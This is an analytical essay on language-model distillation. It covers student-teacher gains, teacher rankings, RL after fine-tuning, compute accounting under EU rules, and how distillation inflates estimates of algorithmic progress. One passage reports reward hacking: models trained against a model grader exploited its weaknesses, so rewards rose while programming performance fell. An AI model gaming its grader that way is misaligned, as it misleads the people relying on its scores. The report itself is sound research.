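The amount of text can't be the main reason. DeepSeek used about 29 times as many tokens as the largest run in 2023, but the thousand examples in *s1* total only about 5 million tokens, a thirtieth of the 2023 run.

The kind of text is a more likely explanation. ChatGPT's conversations from early 2023 mostly gave conclusions with a short explanation, so the student could copy the form of an answer without learning how to reach it. Long reasoning traces show the intermediate work and also teach the student to use more computation on each question. On a set of competition problems from 2024, R1 averaged 8,793 tokens of reasoning per problem, while GPT-4o's entire responses averaged 711 tokens. But extra computation isn't enough by itself. When DeepSeek had GPT-4o answer each AIME problem 64 times and took the most common answer, GPT-4o's score rose only from 9.3%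 to 13.4%.

The tests also changed. A competition problem contains everything needed to solve it, so a student model that reasons more carefully will solve more of them. But a model that never learned who sang a particular song can't work it out by reasoning carefully. Natural Questions tests recall of facts like this, so it was hard to improve scores on it through imitation.

Stronger starting models probably mattered most, and a nearly direct comparison supports this. Bespoke Labs published 17,000 examples distilled from R1 and trained students of two sizes on them. The 32-billion-parameter student scored 63.3% on AIME 2024, more than double the 26.7% of Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. The 7-billion-parameter student scored 14.3%, according to *OpenThoughts* (Guha, Marten and colleagues, 2025), slightly below the 15.0% that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scores without such training.

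No one has fine-tuned the LLaMA models of 2023 on modern traces, so we don't know how much the base models and the traces each contributed. The two sets of results conflict less than they appear to, because Gudibande and colleagues found that narrow imitation worked and that a better base model would help more than extra data, and the successes of 2025 were mostly narrow imitation on better base models.

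### Small students and missing facts

A small student can make up for some of its weakness with more data. OpenThoughts, an open project to find out what makes a good set of reasoning examples, trained a series of 7-billion-parameter students. Their AIME 2024 scores rose from 29.3% with 114,000 examples to 60.7% with about a million and 69.0% with 1.2 million. The selection of questions and the teacher also improved, so the gains didn't come from quantity alone. Still, the last student needed 1,200 times as many examples as *s1* to get a similar kind of result from a model less than a quarter of the size.

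Size limits some abilities more than others. DeepSeek's smallest student, with 1.5 billion parameters, scored three times as high as GPT-4o on AIME. On GPQA Diamond it scored 33.8%, not far above the 25% expected from guessing among four options, while GPT-4o scored 49.9%. It was also well behind GPT-4o on LiveCodeBench. Claims that such a model outperforms the best closed models hold almost only for competition mathematics.

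Facts are a particular problem because the student can't work them out. It can recompute a forgotten sum, but not the date of a treaty. It can learn that date from a trace that mentions it, but most questions on a general knowledge test will be about other facts. On the multiple-choice questions of Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very difficult expert questions, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 12.7% and the best OpenThoughts student scored 10.2%. Scores this low may mostly reflect guessing, but training on 1.2 million traces clearly didn't give the student the missing expertise.

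Training on reasoning examples may even make a model worse at recalling facts. After DeepSeek fine-tuned V3-Base on its few thousand examples, the model correctly answered 17.8% of the questions in SimpleQA, a test of obscure facts. R1-Zero, which started from the same base model and learned by RL, correctly answered 30.3%. DeepSeek doesn't give V3-Base's score on this test, so RL may have improved recall instead.

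### Gains that stay in one subject

Guha and colleagues report more than 1,000 controlled experiments. In most of them, they fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 31,600 examples and changed one choice at a time. Two of the experiments show how far a gain spreads. One used only programming questions and the other only mathematics questions, and both used QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from the Qwen family, as the teacher. The scores are averages over two or three benchmarks per subject.

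| Training questions | Mathematics (%) | Programming (%) | Science (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.3 | 17.3 | 29.3 |
| Programming | 58.7 | 29.5 | 44.6 |
| Mathematics | 71.6 | 10.9 | 53.2 |

Some general ability passes through the traces, since both students improved a lot at science without seeing any science questions. But the student trained on mathematics lost more than a third of its programming score. It may have forgotten some programming, or it may only have stopped presenting its code in the form the tests require. Either way, this matters for estimates of progress because the measured benefit of distillation depends heavily on whether the benchmarks resemble the training questions.

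### Strong models that teach badly

In the OpenThoughts experiments, QwQ-32B was a better teacher than DeepSeek-R1, even though DeepSeek-R1 is the stronger model overall. DeepSeek-R1 leads by 8% on GPQA Diamond and by 23% on JEEBench, a set of questions from an Indian engineering entrance exam. Students trained on QwQ-32B's answers to programming questions scored 1.9 points higher on average than those trained on DeepSeek-R1's, and the difference was 2.6 points for mathematical questions. A third teacher, Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning-plus, did far worse. A student trained on its programming traces averaged 0.5% on the programming tests.

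Muennighoff and colleagues also tried several teachers on their thousand questions. Replacing Gemini's traces with R1's raised the student's score on AIME 2025, a newer set of problems, from 26.7% to 50.0%. Traces from Anthropic's Claude 3.7 gave worse results than R1's, though the researchers don't say by how much.

Nobody has a good explanation for these rankings. A student may learn more easily from text resembling what it would write itself. That would fit QwQ-32B and the OpenThoughts students, which all came from the Qwen family, but it doesn't explain the R1 and Claude comparison so simply. Lambert, in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, reports that the leading open projects have struggled to switch to the strongest models as teachers, and that the best teacher is often a smaller, surprising one. A developer with access to the world's best model therefore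 can't assume that its text will make the best training data, and a student's quality is weak evidence of which teacher it had.

### Where RL has to take over

DeepSeek trained R1-Zero without a teacher's traces, so RL can work without them, but only if the starting model already succeeds sometimes. DeepSeek first tried RL on a 7-billion-parameter model and a 16-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model, and neither made meaningful progress on AIME. As their answers got longer, they began to repeat themselves, and the extra reasoning didn't improve their accuracy. RL then worked on larger models. It later worked on Qwen2-Math-7B too, a small model that already specialised in mathematics, so size isn't the only thing that matters. As in the five-step example, the model has to solve enough problems at the start for successes to show up in its groups of attempts.

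Supervised fine-tuning on a teacher's text can provide that start. Lambert says distillation is used mainly in the fine-tuning or midtraining before RL, and thinks it helps most when a developer enters a new field. For research-level physics, for instance, a developer could collect problems, have a leading model answer them and train on the answers. The developer would then begin a long process of generating more data, filtering it and doing extensive RL. Lambert also thinks distillation contributes less to the final model than it used to, because developers have scaled up RL so much.

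Beren, a blogger who works at the AI company Zyphra, calls distilled traces helpful but optional. A developer without a teacher could sample many answers from its own model, keep the correct ones, fine-tune on them and repeat, though this would take more compute. Beren thinks the main difficulties are building varied training tasks, making them hard to cheat at, and getting reliable grades, none of which a teacher's traces solve. R1-Zero supports the claim that traces are optional for a very large model, but DeepSeek's failures with small models suggest that they may be nearly indispensable for a developer without much compute.

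RL can add a lot on top of distillation. AceReason and Skywork-OR1 both started from DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter student, which scored 51.3% on AIME 2024 when the OpenThoughts team tested it. AceReason scored 71.0% after RL on roughly 57,000 problems, and Skywork-OR1 scored 68.3% after RL on roughly 119,000. The OpenThoughts student reached 69.0% without RL, by training on more and better examples, so DeepSeek's student was still some way from the limit of what imitation could do for a model of its size.

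The order reverses for tasks without a reliable grader. No simple program can check whether an essay is good, and a model trained for long against another model's scores learns to exploit the grader's weaknesses. When this happened at DeepSeek, rewards rose while performance on programming problems fell. For writing and similar tasks, DeepSeek relied more on supervised examples and used RL with model graders only in the last 400 of the final round's 1,700 steps.

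### Can a student surpass its teacher?

A student that imitated its teacher perfectly would match it but not surpass it, so Gudibande and colleagues describe the teacher's ability as a rough upper bound. The best students of 2025 came close to that bound on AIME. The *s1* model solved one fewer problem than Gemini, and DeepSeek's 32-billion-parameter student scored 1.4 points below the version of R1 that generated its traces, though it trailed by 8.6 points on GPQA Diamond.

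Filtering could in principle make a student better than its teacher. If a teacher solves a problem in 30% of its attempts and the developer keeps only the correct ones, the student trains on data that is better than the teacher's average output. For example, DeepSeek fine-tuned V3-Base on the same 800,000 examples it used for the small students, and the resulting model scored 78.1% on AIME, against 74.0% for the intermediate R1 that had written the traces. It also scored slightly higher on GPQA Diamond and LiveCodeBench. (*Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey, describes this stage as continuing from the intermediate R1, but DeepSeek's appendix gives V3-Base as the starting point.) The set also included about 200,000 examples of other kinds, so filtering may not account for the whole improvement.

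The OpenThoughts team found no such benefit. They generated twice as many answers as they needed, filtered them in various ways, and compared the filtered answers with a random half. Having a GPT model verify the mathematics answers lowered the student's average mathematics score from 64.8% to 61.4%. Removing wrong answers also tends to remove the hardest questions, which may be the most useful ones. The two findings are compatible if filtering matters mainly when the student is about as capable as the teacher. A 7-billion-parameter student is so far behind the teacher that the teacher's mistakes don't limit its performance.

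A student taught by several specialist models could also be better overall than any of them, even if it beat none of them in their own subjects. Lambert expects developers to rely more on this approach, in the form of on-policy distillation from multiple teachers. This method combines existing abilities and doesn't by itself create one that no teacher had.

RL after distillation has no such ceiling, because the grader compares the student's answer with the correct one rather than with the teacher's. R1 learned first from R1-Zero's traces and then from two rounds of RL. It beat R1-Zero on AIME (79.8% to 77.9%) and LiveCodeBench (65.9% to 50.0%), but remained behind on GPQA Diamond and on a Chinese mathematics competition, where R1-Zero led by 88.1% to 78.8%. Both models were built on V3-Base, so a student can pass a teacher of the same size in this way. The evidence is weaker for small students.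 Even after RL, AceReason scored 71.0% on AIME, below the 74.0% of the much larger model whose traces it was first trained on.

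## Whose compute counts, and how much the student saves

After a short round of fine-tuning, DeepSeek's 32-billion-parameter student scored 72.6% on AIME, compared with 79.8% for the finished R1. A developer who already had the student's base model and the 800,000 examples could repeat the fine-tuning for a few thousand dollars of chip time, but one who had neither would first need to train two large models. Both ways of counting the student's cost are fair, and claims about how much compute distillation saves often disagree only because people count from different starting points.

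### Four ways to count

The full cost of a student is

C_total = C_student + C_generation + C_teacher/n

C_student covers the student's pretraining and its fine-tuning on the teacher's text. C_generation is the compute the teacher uses to write that text, and C_teacher is the compute used to train the teacher. The teacher may have other uses, so C_teacher is split across n uses in total. If n = 1, all of C_teacher counts toward the one student, and if n is very large, almost none of it does.

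The narrowest convention counts only the student's fine-tuning compute. Databases of AI models usually count all of C_student, which also includes pretraining. A third convention adds C_generation, and the widest also adds some or all of the teacher's training compute.

Training takes about 6 operations per parameter per token, but writing text takes only the 2 needed for prediction.

### One student, four totals

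One pass over DeepSeek's 4.3 billion tokens of examples with the 32-billion-parameter student costs

6 × (3.2 × 10¹⁰) × (4.3 × 10⁹) ≈ 8 × 10²⁰ FLOP

According to *DeepSeek-R1*, the company made two or three passes, so the fine-tuning actually cost about 1.7 to 2.5 × 10²¹ FLOP.

R1 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for each token. Writing the examples therefore took at least

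2 × (3.7 × 10¹⁰) × (4.3 × 10⁹) ≈ 3 × 10²⁰ FLOP

The true figure is higher than this minimum, because DeepSeek also generated the wrong answers it threw away. The company reports that creating the data took 5,000 chip-hours on Nvidia H800s. At full 16-bit speed that would be about 2 × 10²² FLOP, but chips usually run far below full speed when they generate text. At a tenth of full speed, the total would be five or six times the minimum.

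The student's base model is Qwen2.5-32B, which its makers pretrained on about 18 trillion tokens. That comes to 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) puts the training compute of the teacher, R1, at about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and a rough check supports this. DeepSeek trained R1's base model, V3-Base, which has the same 37 billion active parameters, on 14.8 trillion tokens. That takes 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. DeepSeek then used 147,000 chip-hours to turn V3-Base into R1-Zero and R1. Even at full 16-bit speed, this adds only about 5 × 10²³ FLOP.

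| What one counts | Total (FLOP) | Multiple of one fine-tuning pass |
|---|---|---|
| One pass of fine-tuning | 8.3 × 10²⁰ | 1 |
| The two or three passes DeepSeek made | 1.7–2.5 × 10²¹ | 2–3 |
| Plus the student's pretraining | 3.5 × 10²⁴ | 4,200 |
| Plus generation of the examples | 3.5 × 10²⁴ | 4,200 |
| Plus a sixth of the teacher's training | 4.1 × 10²⁴ | 5,000 |
| Plus all of the teacher's training | 7.5 × 10²⁴ | 9,000 |

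Depending on which compute is counted, the total varies almost ten-thousandfold if the student makes one pass over the examples, and 3,000- to 4,500-fold with the number of passes DeepSeek made. Most of the difference comes from counting the student's own pretraining. Adding all of the teacher's training compute only doubles the total, and adding the compute for generating the examples barely changes it.

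### What each total is good for

Fine-tuning compute is how much more compute a developer needs once they have a base model and a dataset. It doesn't measure how efficiently one can produce a capable model, though people sometimes use it that way. Wani, Page and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Distilled Language Models*, conclude that making a distilled 8-billion-parameter model takes over 2,000 times less compute than training the ordinary version. They compare 8.5 × 10²⁰ FLOP for generation and fine-tuning with 1.7 × 10²⁴ for pretraining Qwen3-8B. But the distilled model is Qwen3-8B with further training, so it needed the same pretraining. With that included, the distilled model was better than the ordinary one and took about 0.05% more compute in total.

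Their inputs are also inaccurate. They assume 750 tokens per example, but DeepSeek reports 5,355 for the R1 dataset. They also count all 685 billion of the teacher's parameters instead of the 37 billion it uses for each token. Correcting both would raise the ratio to about 3,300, but would not make it more meaningful.

Estimates of software progress normally use C_student. By this count, DeepSeek's student and the ordinary Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct used nearly the same compute, since the distillation added less than a tenth of a percent. Yet the student scored almost 46 points higher on AIME. Compute can't explain any of that difference, so the estimates assign all of it to the residual.

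Generation can take far more compute than it did for R1's examples. The team behind Olmo 3, a family of open models that Lambert helped build, used millions of chip-hours to produce synthetic data, according to Interconnects. A million hours on Nvidia's H100 at a tenth of full speed is about 3.6 × 10²³ FLOP, roughly a thousand times the minimum for DeepSeek's dataset. Olmo's team used other chips too, so this is only an order-of-magnitude estimate. Much of the synthetic text may never be used to train the student.

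A developer without that many chips can buy the text instead. Interconnects describes distillation as "a shortcut to more compute for anyone", and as less risky than a cluster because the customer pays only for what it uses. The provider's price covers the cost of running the teacher and, if the provider makes a profit, some of the cost of training it. The customer therefore pays for part of C_teacher/n in money, although the usual compute figures leave this out.

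Choosing n is hard because R1's uses can keep growing. DeepSeek trained six small students on the same examples, which suggests n = 6, but it also served R1 to the public, and anyone can download R1 and train more students. Each new use would lower every earlier student's share, so a student's official compute would keep falling long after its training ended. Dividing by tokens gives a very different answer. If R1 wrote 10 trillion tokens over its lifetime (an invented figure), the 4.3 billion tokens for this student would account for 0.04% of R1's training compute, or 1.7 × 10²¹ FLOP. That is over 2,000 times less than with n = 1.

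How much of the teacher's training compute to count depends on what the total is for. An estimate of how little compute a follower needs to match an existing model can leave out the teacher's training, because it has already happened. An estimate of the compute it took to reach a capability for the first time should include all of it. It can also make sense to count only the training that gave the teacher the ability in question, which for R1's reasoning would be the RL and related steps, at most about 5 × 10²³ FLOP. But DeepSeek's RL failed on smaller general models, so V3-Base's pretraining contributed to the reasoning too.

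### A scaling law for students

Experiments can show whether distillation still saves compute when the teacher's compute is counted. In *Distillation Scaling Laws*, Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025) trained teachers and students with 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters on up to 512 billion tokens of English web text. The students started from random parameters and learned only from the teacher's full probabilities, so this was soft-label distillation used as pretraining.

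The researchers fitted a formula that predicts the student's loss:

L_S = L_T + G × (A/N_S^α + B/D_S^β)^γ

G = L_T^(−c₀) × [1 + (L_T / (d₁ × L₀))^(1/f₁)]^(−c₁f₁)

L_S is the student's loss on real text, and L_T is the teacher's. N_S is the number of parameters in the student, and D_S is the number of tokens it trains on. L₀ is the loss the same student would reach by ordinary training on the same number of tokens. The remaining letters are constants that the researchers estimated from their experiments, and they differ from the constants in the ordinary scaling law.

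The last bracket in the first equation works like an ordinary scaling law, so it shrinks as the student grows or sees more text. G measures how hard the teacher is to imitate. As the teacher improves, L_T falls but G rises, at a rate that changes around the point where L_T/L₀ equals d₁. Past a certain strength, the rise in G outweighs the fall in L_T, so improving the teacher further makes the student worse. Researchers call this the capacity gap. Busbridge and colleagues reproduced it in toy problems, where a strong teacher had learned patterns that the student could not represent, at the expense of simpler patterns that the student could represent. Something similar may explain why the OpenThoughts students learned less from DeepSeek-R1 than from the weaker QwQ-32B, although those students learned from text.

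The formula predicts losses to within about 1%, but it can't account for the experimental finding that a student larger than a weak teacher can end up with a lower loss than the teacher. The formula includes the teacher's loss but not its size, so a small teacher trained for a long time is as useful as a large one with the same loss, and it takes much less compute to run.

Busbridge and colleagues then added up the compute. In simplified form, their count is

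C ≈ 6 × N_S × D_S + 2 × N_T × D_S + 6 × N_T × D_T

N_T and D_T are the teacher's parameters and training tokens. The three terms correspond to C_student, C_generation and C_teacher, except that here the teacher assigns probabilities to existing text instead of generating new text. The researchers compared four scenarios by including or leaving out the second and third terms.

If the teacher's training compute isn't counted, distillation beats ordinary training at modest compute budgets. With enough compute, ordinary training catches up, because both methods are limited by what a network of the student's size can represent. Ordinary training needs more compute to catch up when the student is larger. If a developer must also train the teacher, and will use it only for this one student, ordinary training works better. Busbridge and colleagues think this should have been expected, since otherwise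 training a teacher first would fit the data better than training the student on it directly.

When the teacher's training compute isn't counted, distillation saves less than many claims about it suggest. A student with 500 million parameters needed roughly three quarters of the compute of ordinary training to reach a loss of 2.4 (a multiplier of 1.3), and one with 10 billion needed about half to reach 2.2 (a multiplier of 2). The paper reports these figures for the scenario that includes the teacher's training, but it also finds that distillation never saves compute in that scenario, so the figures must belong to one that leaves the teacher's training out.

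These numbers also show how many students a teacher needs. A developer recovers the cost of the teacher when

n ≥ C_teacher / (C_ordinary − C_distilled)

where C_ordinary is the compute for training one student normally and C_distilled the compute for distilling it from a teacher that already exists. If each student needs half the ordinary compute, and the teacher cost ten times as much as one ordinary student, the developer has to train 20 students to break even. A company that also sells access to the teacher can spread its cost much more widely.

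The law may not carry over to today's distillation. Busbridge and colleagues expect their broad findings to hold for students trained on sampled text, but didn't test this. Their models also scored close to chance on tests of mathematics and academic knowledge, so the experiments couldn't measure a gain in reasoning like the one DeepSeek's students made. The general point about counting the teacher's compute is more certain than the exact savings.

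### How official rules count

Regulators have to choose how to count training compute because some legal duties depend on it. Under the European Union's AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP is presumed to pose systemic risk, and its developer must evaluate it, report serious incidents and protect it against theft. When the Act passed, there was no standard way to count, as *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) pointed out. The Act's preamble includes "synthetic data generation" in the total but doesn't mention training the teacher model.

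The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) state that developers should generally count all compute that contributes to a model's capabilities. If they start from an existing model, the compute used to train it also counts. If they train on synthetic data that is not public, they must count the compute used to generate it, including rejected samples. For example, a developer who generates 100 answers and keeps the best 10 has to count the compute for all 100.

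The Commission exempts the compute used to generate public synthetic data, because such text may be impossible to tell apart from other public text. This exemption covers the chatbot answers DeepSeek found in its web pages. The Commission also exempts the compute used to train "parent" models for distillation and reward models for RL. The European rule therefore counts C_student + C_generation, which effectively sets n to infinity.

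The exemption for teachers seems to have come late. In *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025) credit a draft by the Commission's AI Office, *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission guidelines* (2025), with counting teachers' compute. They want to count it too, because a developer could otherwise train a strong teacher, distil it into a student and report only the student's compute. They criticise the guidance of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, for allowing this.

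Casper and colleagues' main example is weaker than it looks. They note that DeepSeek distilled R1 into V3, the finished chat model, but that V3's widely quoted budget of $6 million leaves out the cost of training R1. They think this made the project look far cheaper than it was. But DeepSeek puts the cost of training R1-Zero and R1, beyond the V3-Base pretraining already in V3's budget, at $294,000. Adding all of it would raise the budget by about 5%. The true addition is larger, because DeepSeek's figure leaves out some earlier experiments on a smaller model, but omitting R1's final training did little to make V3 look cheap.

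Casper and colleagues also make an exception, for open resources that already exist and that a developer gets for free. Applied to DeepSeek's 32-billion-parameter student, the two sets of rules give similar totals for quite different reasons:

| Part of the cost | European Commission | Casper and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | Counts | Counts |
| Generating the examples | Counts if the examples are not public | Counts |
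| Pretraining Qwen2.5-32B | Counts | Exempt, because the model was already open |
| Training R1 | Exempt | Counts, because DeepSeek trained it |
| Total for DeepSeek | 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 4.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP |

The two totals share less than a thousandth of their compute. If another developer had downloaded R1 after its release and trained the same student, the total under the proposal by Casper and colleagues would be only a few times 10²¹ FLOP. They see a related loophole, in which a developer releases part of its own work to avoid counting it, and suggest still counting resources the developer released in roughly the previous six months. The Commission's exemption for public synthetic data has no such time limit, so a developer might avoid counting the compute used to generate its synthetic data by publishing the data.

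According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, someone who fine-tunes another developer's model takes on a provider's duties only if the fine-tuning uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. For Qwen2.5-32B, a third is more than 10²⁴ FLOP. Distillation from R1 nearly tripled the model's score on a hard mathematics test with a few thousandths of that amount, so a compute threshold misses this kind of change.

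If teachers were counted in full, a student of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra would be assigned about 9.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, more than 90 times the European threshold, even if it were tiny and could do only one thing. Dividing by n would help, but an outside developer doesn't know how many other uses a closed teacher has. It usually doesn't know the teacher's size either, so even C_generation is uncertain. Casper and colleagues would let developers estimate such figures from the price they paid and the market price of compute.

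The Commission accepts estimates with an error of up to 30%. In the worked example, leaving out the teacher's compute changes the total by a factor of two, so the choice of whether to count it matters more than the permitted error.

### Savings measured on real models

No one has trained the same large model with and without a teacher and published the compute needed to reach equal ability. The available estimates compare models that differ in other ways too. Epoch AI collected several of them, and the table adds the results from *Distillation Scaling Laws*.

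| Comparison | Estimated saving | What it saves |
|---|---|---|
| R1's Qwen students, on MATH | Several orders of magnitude | Pretraining compute |
| R1's Qwen students, on GPQA Diamond | Several-fold | Pretraining compute |
| Olmo 3 and the best open models of its size | Sixfold, as an upper bound | Training tokens |
| OpenAI's "mini" models and their larger originals | Perhaps several-fold | Parameters |
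| Busbridge and colleagues' students | 1.3-fold to twofold | FLOP, with the teacher's training free |

Epoch AI describes the R1 students as examples of soft-label distillation, which trains a student on the teacher's probabilities, but DeepSeek fine-tuned them on text R1 had generated. A developer can therefore get the savings with text bought from a closed model, without access to the teacher's probabilities.

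Olmo 3 outperformed the best open models of its size on several benchmarks after training on a sixth as many tokens. Distillation was only one part of its training, and better filtering or a better mix of data may have produced much of the gain. Epoch AI therefore treats a sixfold saving as the most that distillation could have achieved.

The evidence from mini models is indirect. OpenAI doesn't publish their sizes, and Epoch AI infers from their speed that they may have several times fewer parameters than the originals. In head-to-head comparisons, people preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only about 56% of the time. But mini models do noticeably worse on some benchmarks, often those that require a lot of factual knowledge. Preference votes may also fail to reveal differences on hard questions, as happened in the 2023 imitation experiment.

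From all this, Epoch AI guesses that a follower can reach about 95% of a leader's performance across many subjects with several times less compute, but probably not ten times less. Epoch AI acknowledges that this is a judgement from poor evidence. It still seems reasonable to compare other claims with it, because the larger estimates of the savings come from narrow tests and the smaller ones from experiments that couldn't measure reasoning.

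### Why the units don't convert

A sixfold saving in tokens may be less than a sixfold saving in compute. Since C ≈ 6 × N × D, the two would be equal if the number of parameters stayed the same and producing the text took no compute, but producing Olmo 3's synthetic text took millions of chip-hours. The comparison also assumes that a rival without a teacher could reach the same ability only by training on six times as many tokens. Developers often train small models on far more text than is efficient, because small models take less compute to run. At that stage each additional token helps little, and a rival could get the same improvement with less compute by training a larger network.

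Savings in parameters are even harder to convert into savings in training compute. A model with a quarter of the parameters uses about a quarter as much compute per token. But if its developer trained it on four times as many tokens, its training took as much compute as the larger model's. Without knowing how much text OpenAI used to train its mini models, we can't tell whether their small size reflects any saving in training compute.

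The scores themselves cause a separate problem. To convert a better score into a compute saving, one has to ask how much more compute ordinary models would need to reach it. If their scores rise by s points for every tenfold increase in compute, a gain of Δ points is equivalent to a multiplier of

M = 10^(Δ/s)

Suppose distillation adds 15 points on each of two tests. On the first, ordinary models gain 20 points per tenfold increase in compute, so M is 5.6. On the second, they gain only 5 points, so M is 1,000. The student improved equally on both, but distillation looks almost 200 times as valuable on the second. When the slope s is small, small errors in s or in the score also change M a lot.

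Narrow tests tend to produce such large multipliers when the training examples target exactly what the tests measure. Most of DeepSeek's examples were mathematics and code, so its students improved on MATH much faster than they would have through general pretraining. These models' MATH scores are also close to the maximum, with R1 at 97.3% and its 7-billion-parameter student at 92.8%. Judged by MATH alone, the student has almost all of its teacher's ability with less than a fifth of the active parameters, but on GPQA Diamond it scores 49.1% to R1's 71.5%.

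Part of the apparent saving may also come from reasoning at length, which the ordinary models used for comparison may not do. Long reasoning shifts some of the compute from training to use, and a developer can get part of the same benefit through RL without a teacher. For example, the 32-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek trained by RL alone scored well above Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on AIME, though below the distilled student. A fair estimate of the compute saved by using a teacher would compare the student with the RL model and include the compute used for that RL.

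### Adding the teacher to the measured savings

Epoch AI's several-fold estimate leaves out the teacher's training. If M is the multiplier that a follower gets from distillation, the saving after adding the other costs is

M × C_student / (C_student + C_generation + C_teacher/n)

If M is 4 for DeepSeek's 32-billion-parameter student, which is a guess within Epoch AI's range, the saving falls to about 3.4 when R1's training compute is split among six students, and to about 1.9 when all of it is counted toward this one. R1 took fairly little compute to train for a teacher, only slightly more than the student itself.

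If the teacher took 100 times as much compute to train as the student, and only one student used it, the two together would need about 25 times as much compute as an ordinary model of the student's ability. The teacher would need at least 34 such students before the method saved compute overall. A follower that buys text from the leader doesn't have to train the teacher, so it still needs only a quarter of the training compute of an ordinary model with the same ability.

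## Why observational estimates cannot tell borrowed capability from better algorithms

An outsider who compares such a follower's model with an ordinary one can see their scores, release dates and approximate compute, but not the purchased text. The follower's model therefore looks four times as efficient. Researchers calculate rates of AI progress from lists of such models, so their estimates combine any borrowed efficiency with the efficiency that developers found for themselves.

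### How a list of models becomes a rate

To turn the earlier equation for capability into a yearly rate, a researcher adds a time trend:

capability = k × log(F) + g × t + b₀ + error

F is training compute, t is the number of years since the list began, and g is how much capability rises per year at fixed compute. The yearly compute multiplier is e^(g/k). The list has no column for the quality of a developer's algorithms, so g includes any capability gain over time that compute doesn't explain.

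Suppose now that some of the models are students. Let d be 1 for a distilled model and 0 for any other, and let M be the compute multiplier that distillation gives. The equation then needs one more term, k × log(M) × d. If the researcher leaves it out, and the share of students on the list rises by s per year, g absorbs the missing term:

measured rate = true rate × Mˢ

Statisticians call d an omitted variable. (The formula assumes that students use about as much compute as other models. They often use less, which causes a further problem, discussed below.)

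Suppose true progress is 2× a year and the distillation multiplier is 4. If the share of students among the most efficient models rises from zero to 100% over two years, s is one half and the measured rate is 2 × √4 = 4× a year. The table shows the compute needed to reach a fixed level of capability, in units of 10²⁴ FLOP.

| Year | Share distilled | Needed with better algorithms alone | Typical compute on the list | Fall over the year |
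|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 16 | 16 | |
| 1 | 50% | 8 | 4 | 4× |
| 2 | 100% | 4 | 1 | 4× |
| 3 | 100% | 2 | 0.5 | 2× |
| 4 | 100% | 1 | 0.25 | 2× |

By the end of the second year everyone has switched to distillation, so the measured rate drops back to 2× as long as M stays at 4. If better teachers raised M to 8 during the third year, the measured rate for that year would be 4× again.

A researcher with data for only the first two years can't discover any of this, because algorithms that improved 4× a year without distillation would have produced the same scores, dates and compute figures. Adding more models to the list would narrow the confidence interval around 4× but wouldn't show how much of the improvement came from distillation and how much from better algorithms.

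### Catch-up and frontier progress

Whether 4× is wrong depends on what it is meant to measure. It is correct as a rate of catch-up progress, because the compute needed for that level of capability did fall fourfold each year. Catch-up progress is also fairly easy to observe by finding the first model to reach some score and then looking for later models that reached it with less compute.

Measuring progress at the frontier requires knowing how good a model would be if it used old methods with today's largest compute budget. Nobody has trained such a model, so researchers estimate its performance by extrapolating from smaller runs or from a statistical fit. If the resulting estimate of progress includes gains from training on a stronger model's text, it overstates how fast the leader improved its methods.

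*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, by Scher, deliberately keeps distilled models in its data. Existing models will normally help to train later ones, so Scher sees no principled reason to exclude distilled models from an estimate of catch-up. This is right as long as followers can still get good teacher models. Followers also benefit from knowing that the goal can be reached and, often, from knowing something about how the leader reached it.

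### The older figure of 3× a year

The best-known estimate of algorithmic progress, from the 2024 paper *Algorithmic progress in language models*, is about 3× a year. It covers 2012 to 2023 and measures capability by pretraining loss. Distillation could not have contributed much to this estimate, since few developers trained on chatbot text before 2023, but the figure is now mainly of historical interest.

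Pretraining loss also does not reflect most of what happens later in training. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet all have a loss of about 0.279, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese report on figures Kaplan published. The three models scored 130, 132.9 and 140.5 on Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Fine-tuning a model on a teacher's reasoning traces could likewise improve it without changing its pretraining loss. Comparing the 3× estimate with newer estimates based on benchmarks is therefore weak evidence of whether progress has accelerated.

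Byrnes (2026) argues in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* that the 3× estimate omits a different variable, because the transformer's advantage over the older LSTM design grows with the size of the training run. Suppose the transformer is N times as efficient as the LSTM at 2018 scale and 10N times as efficient at 2025 scale. If developers had switched in 2018 and then only trained larger models, the method would still have found a tenfold improvement in algorithms, or about 1.4× a year, even though nobody improved an algorithm in that period. Byrnes, who disclaims any expertise in training language models, guesses that changes to the core learning algorithm since 2018, apart from the transformer, have together improved efficiency less than tenfold.

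### One scale for 38 benchmarks

For *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho and colleagues collected 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks. They assumed that a model of capability C gets a score of

σ(α × (C − D))

on a benchmark of difficulty D. The function σ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1, and α describes how widely the benchmark's questions vary in difficulty. Fitting all the scores together puts every model on one scale, where the GPT-4 of March 2023 is at 1.60 and GPT-5 at its high setting is at 2.65.

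The paper's central estimate of 6× a year depends on k, and the three Llama families behind it, with four models in each, disagree:

| Family used to estimate k | k | Rate among the most capable models | Rate among the most efficient models |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | 0.18 | 5× (2–10) | 8× (6–10) |
| Llama 2 | 0.20 | 4× (1–10) | 4× (3–6) |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.12 | 20× (7–50) | 30× (20–40) |

The ranges are 95% confidence intervals. The third column uses only models that were among the best in the world when they came out, and the last column uses models with the highest b, meaning the most capability for their compute. The central estimates are 6× and 9×.

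Ho and colleagues excluded distilled models from this analysis. They wanted to measure how capability relates to the compute of the final training run, and reasoned that a teacher model or a large amount of synthetic data could distort that relationship.

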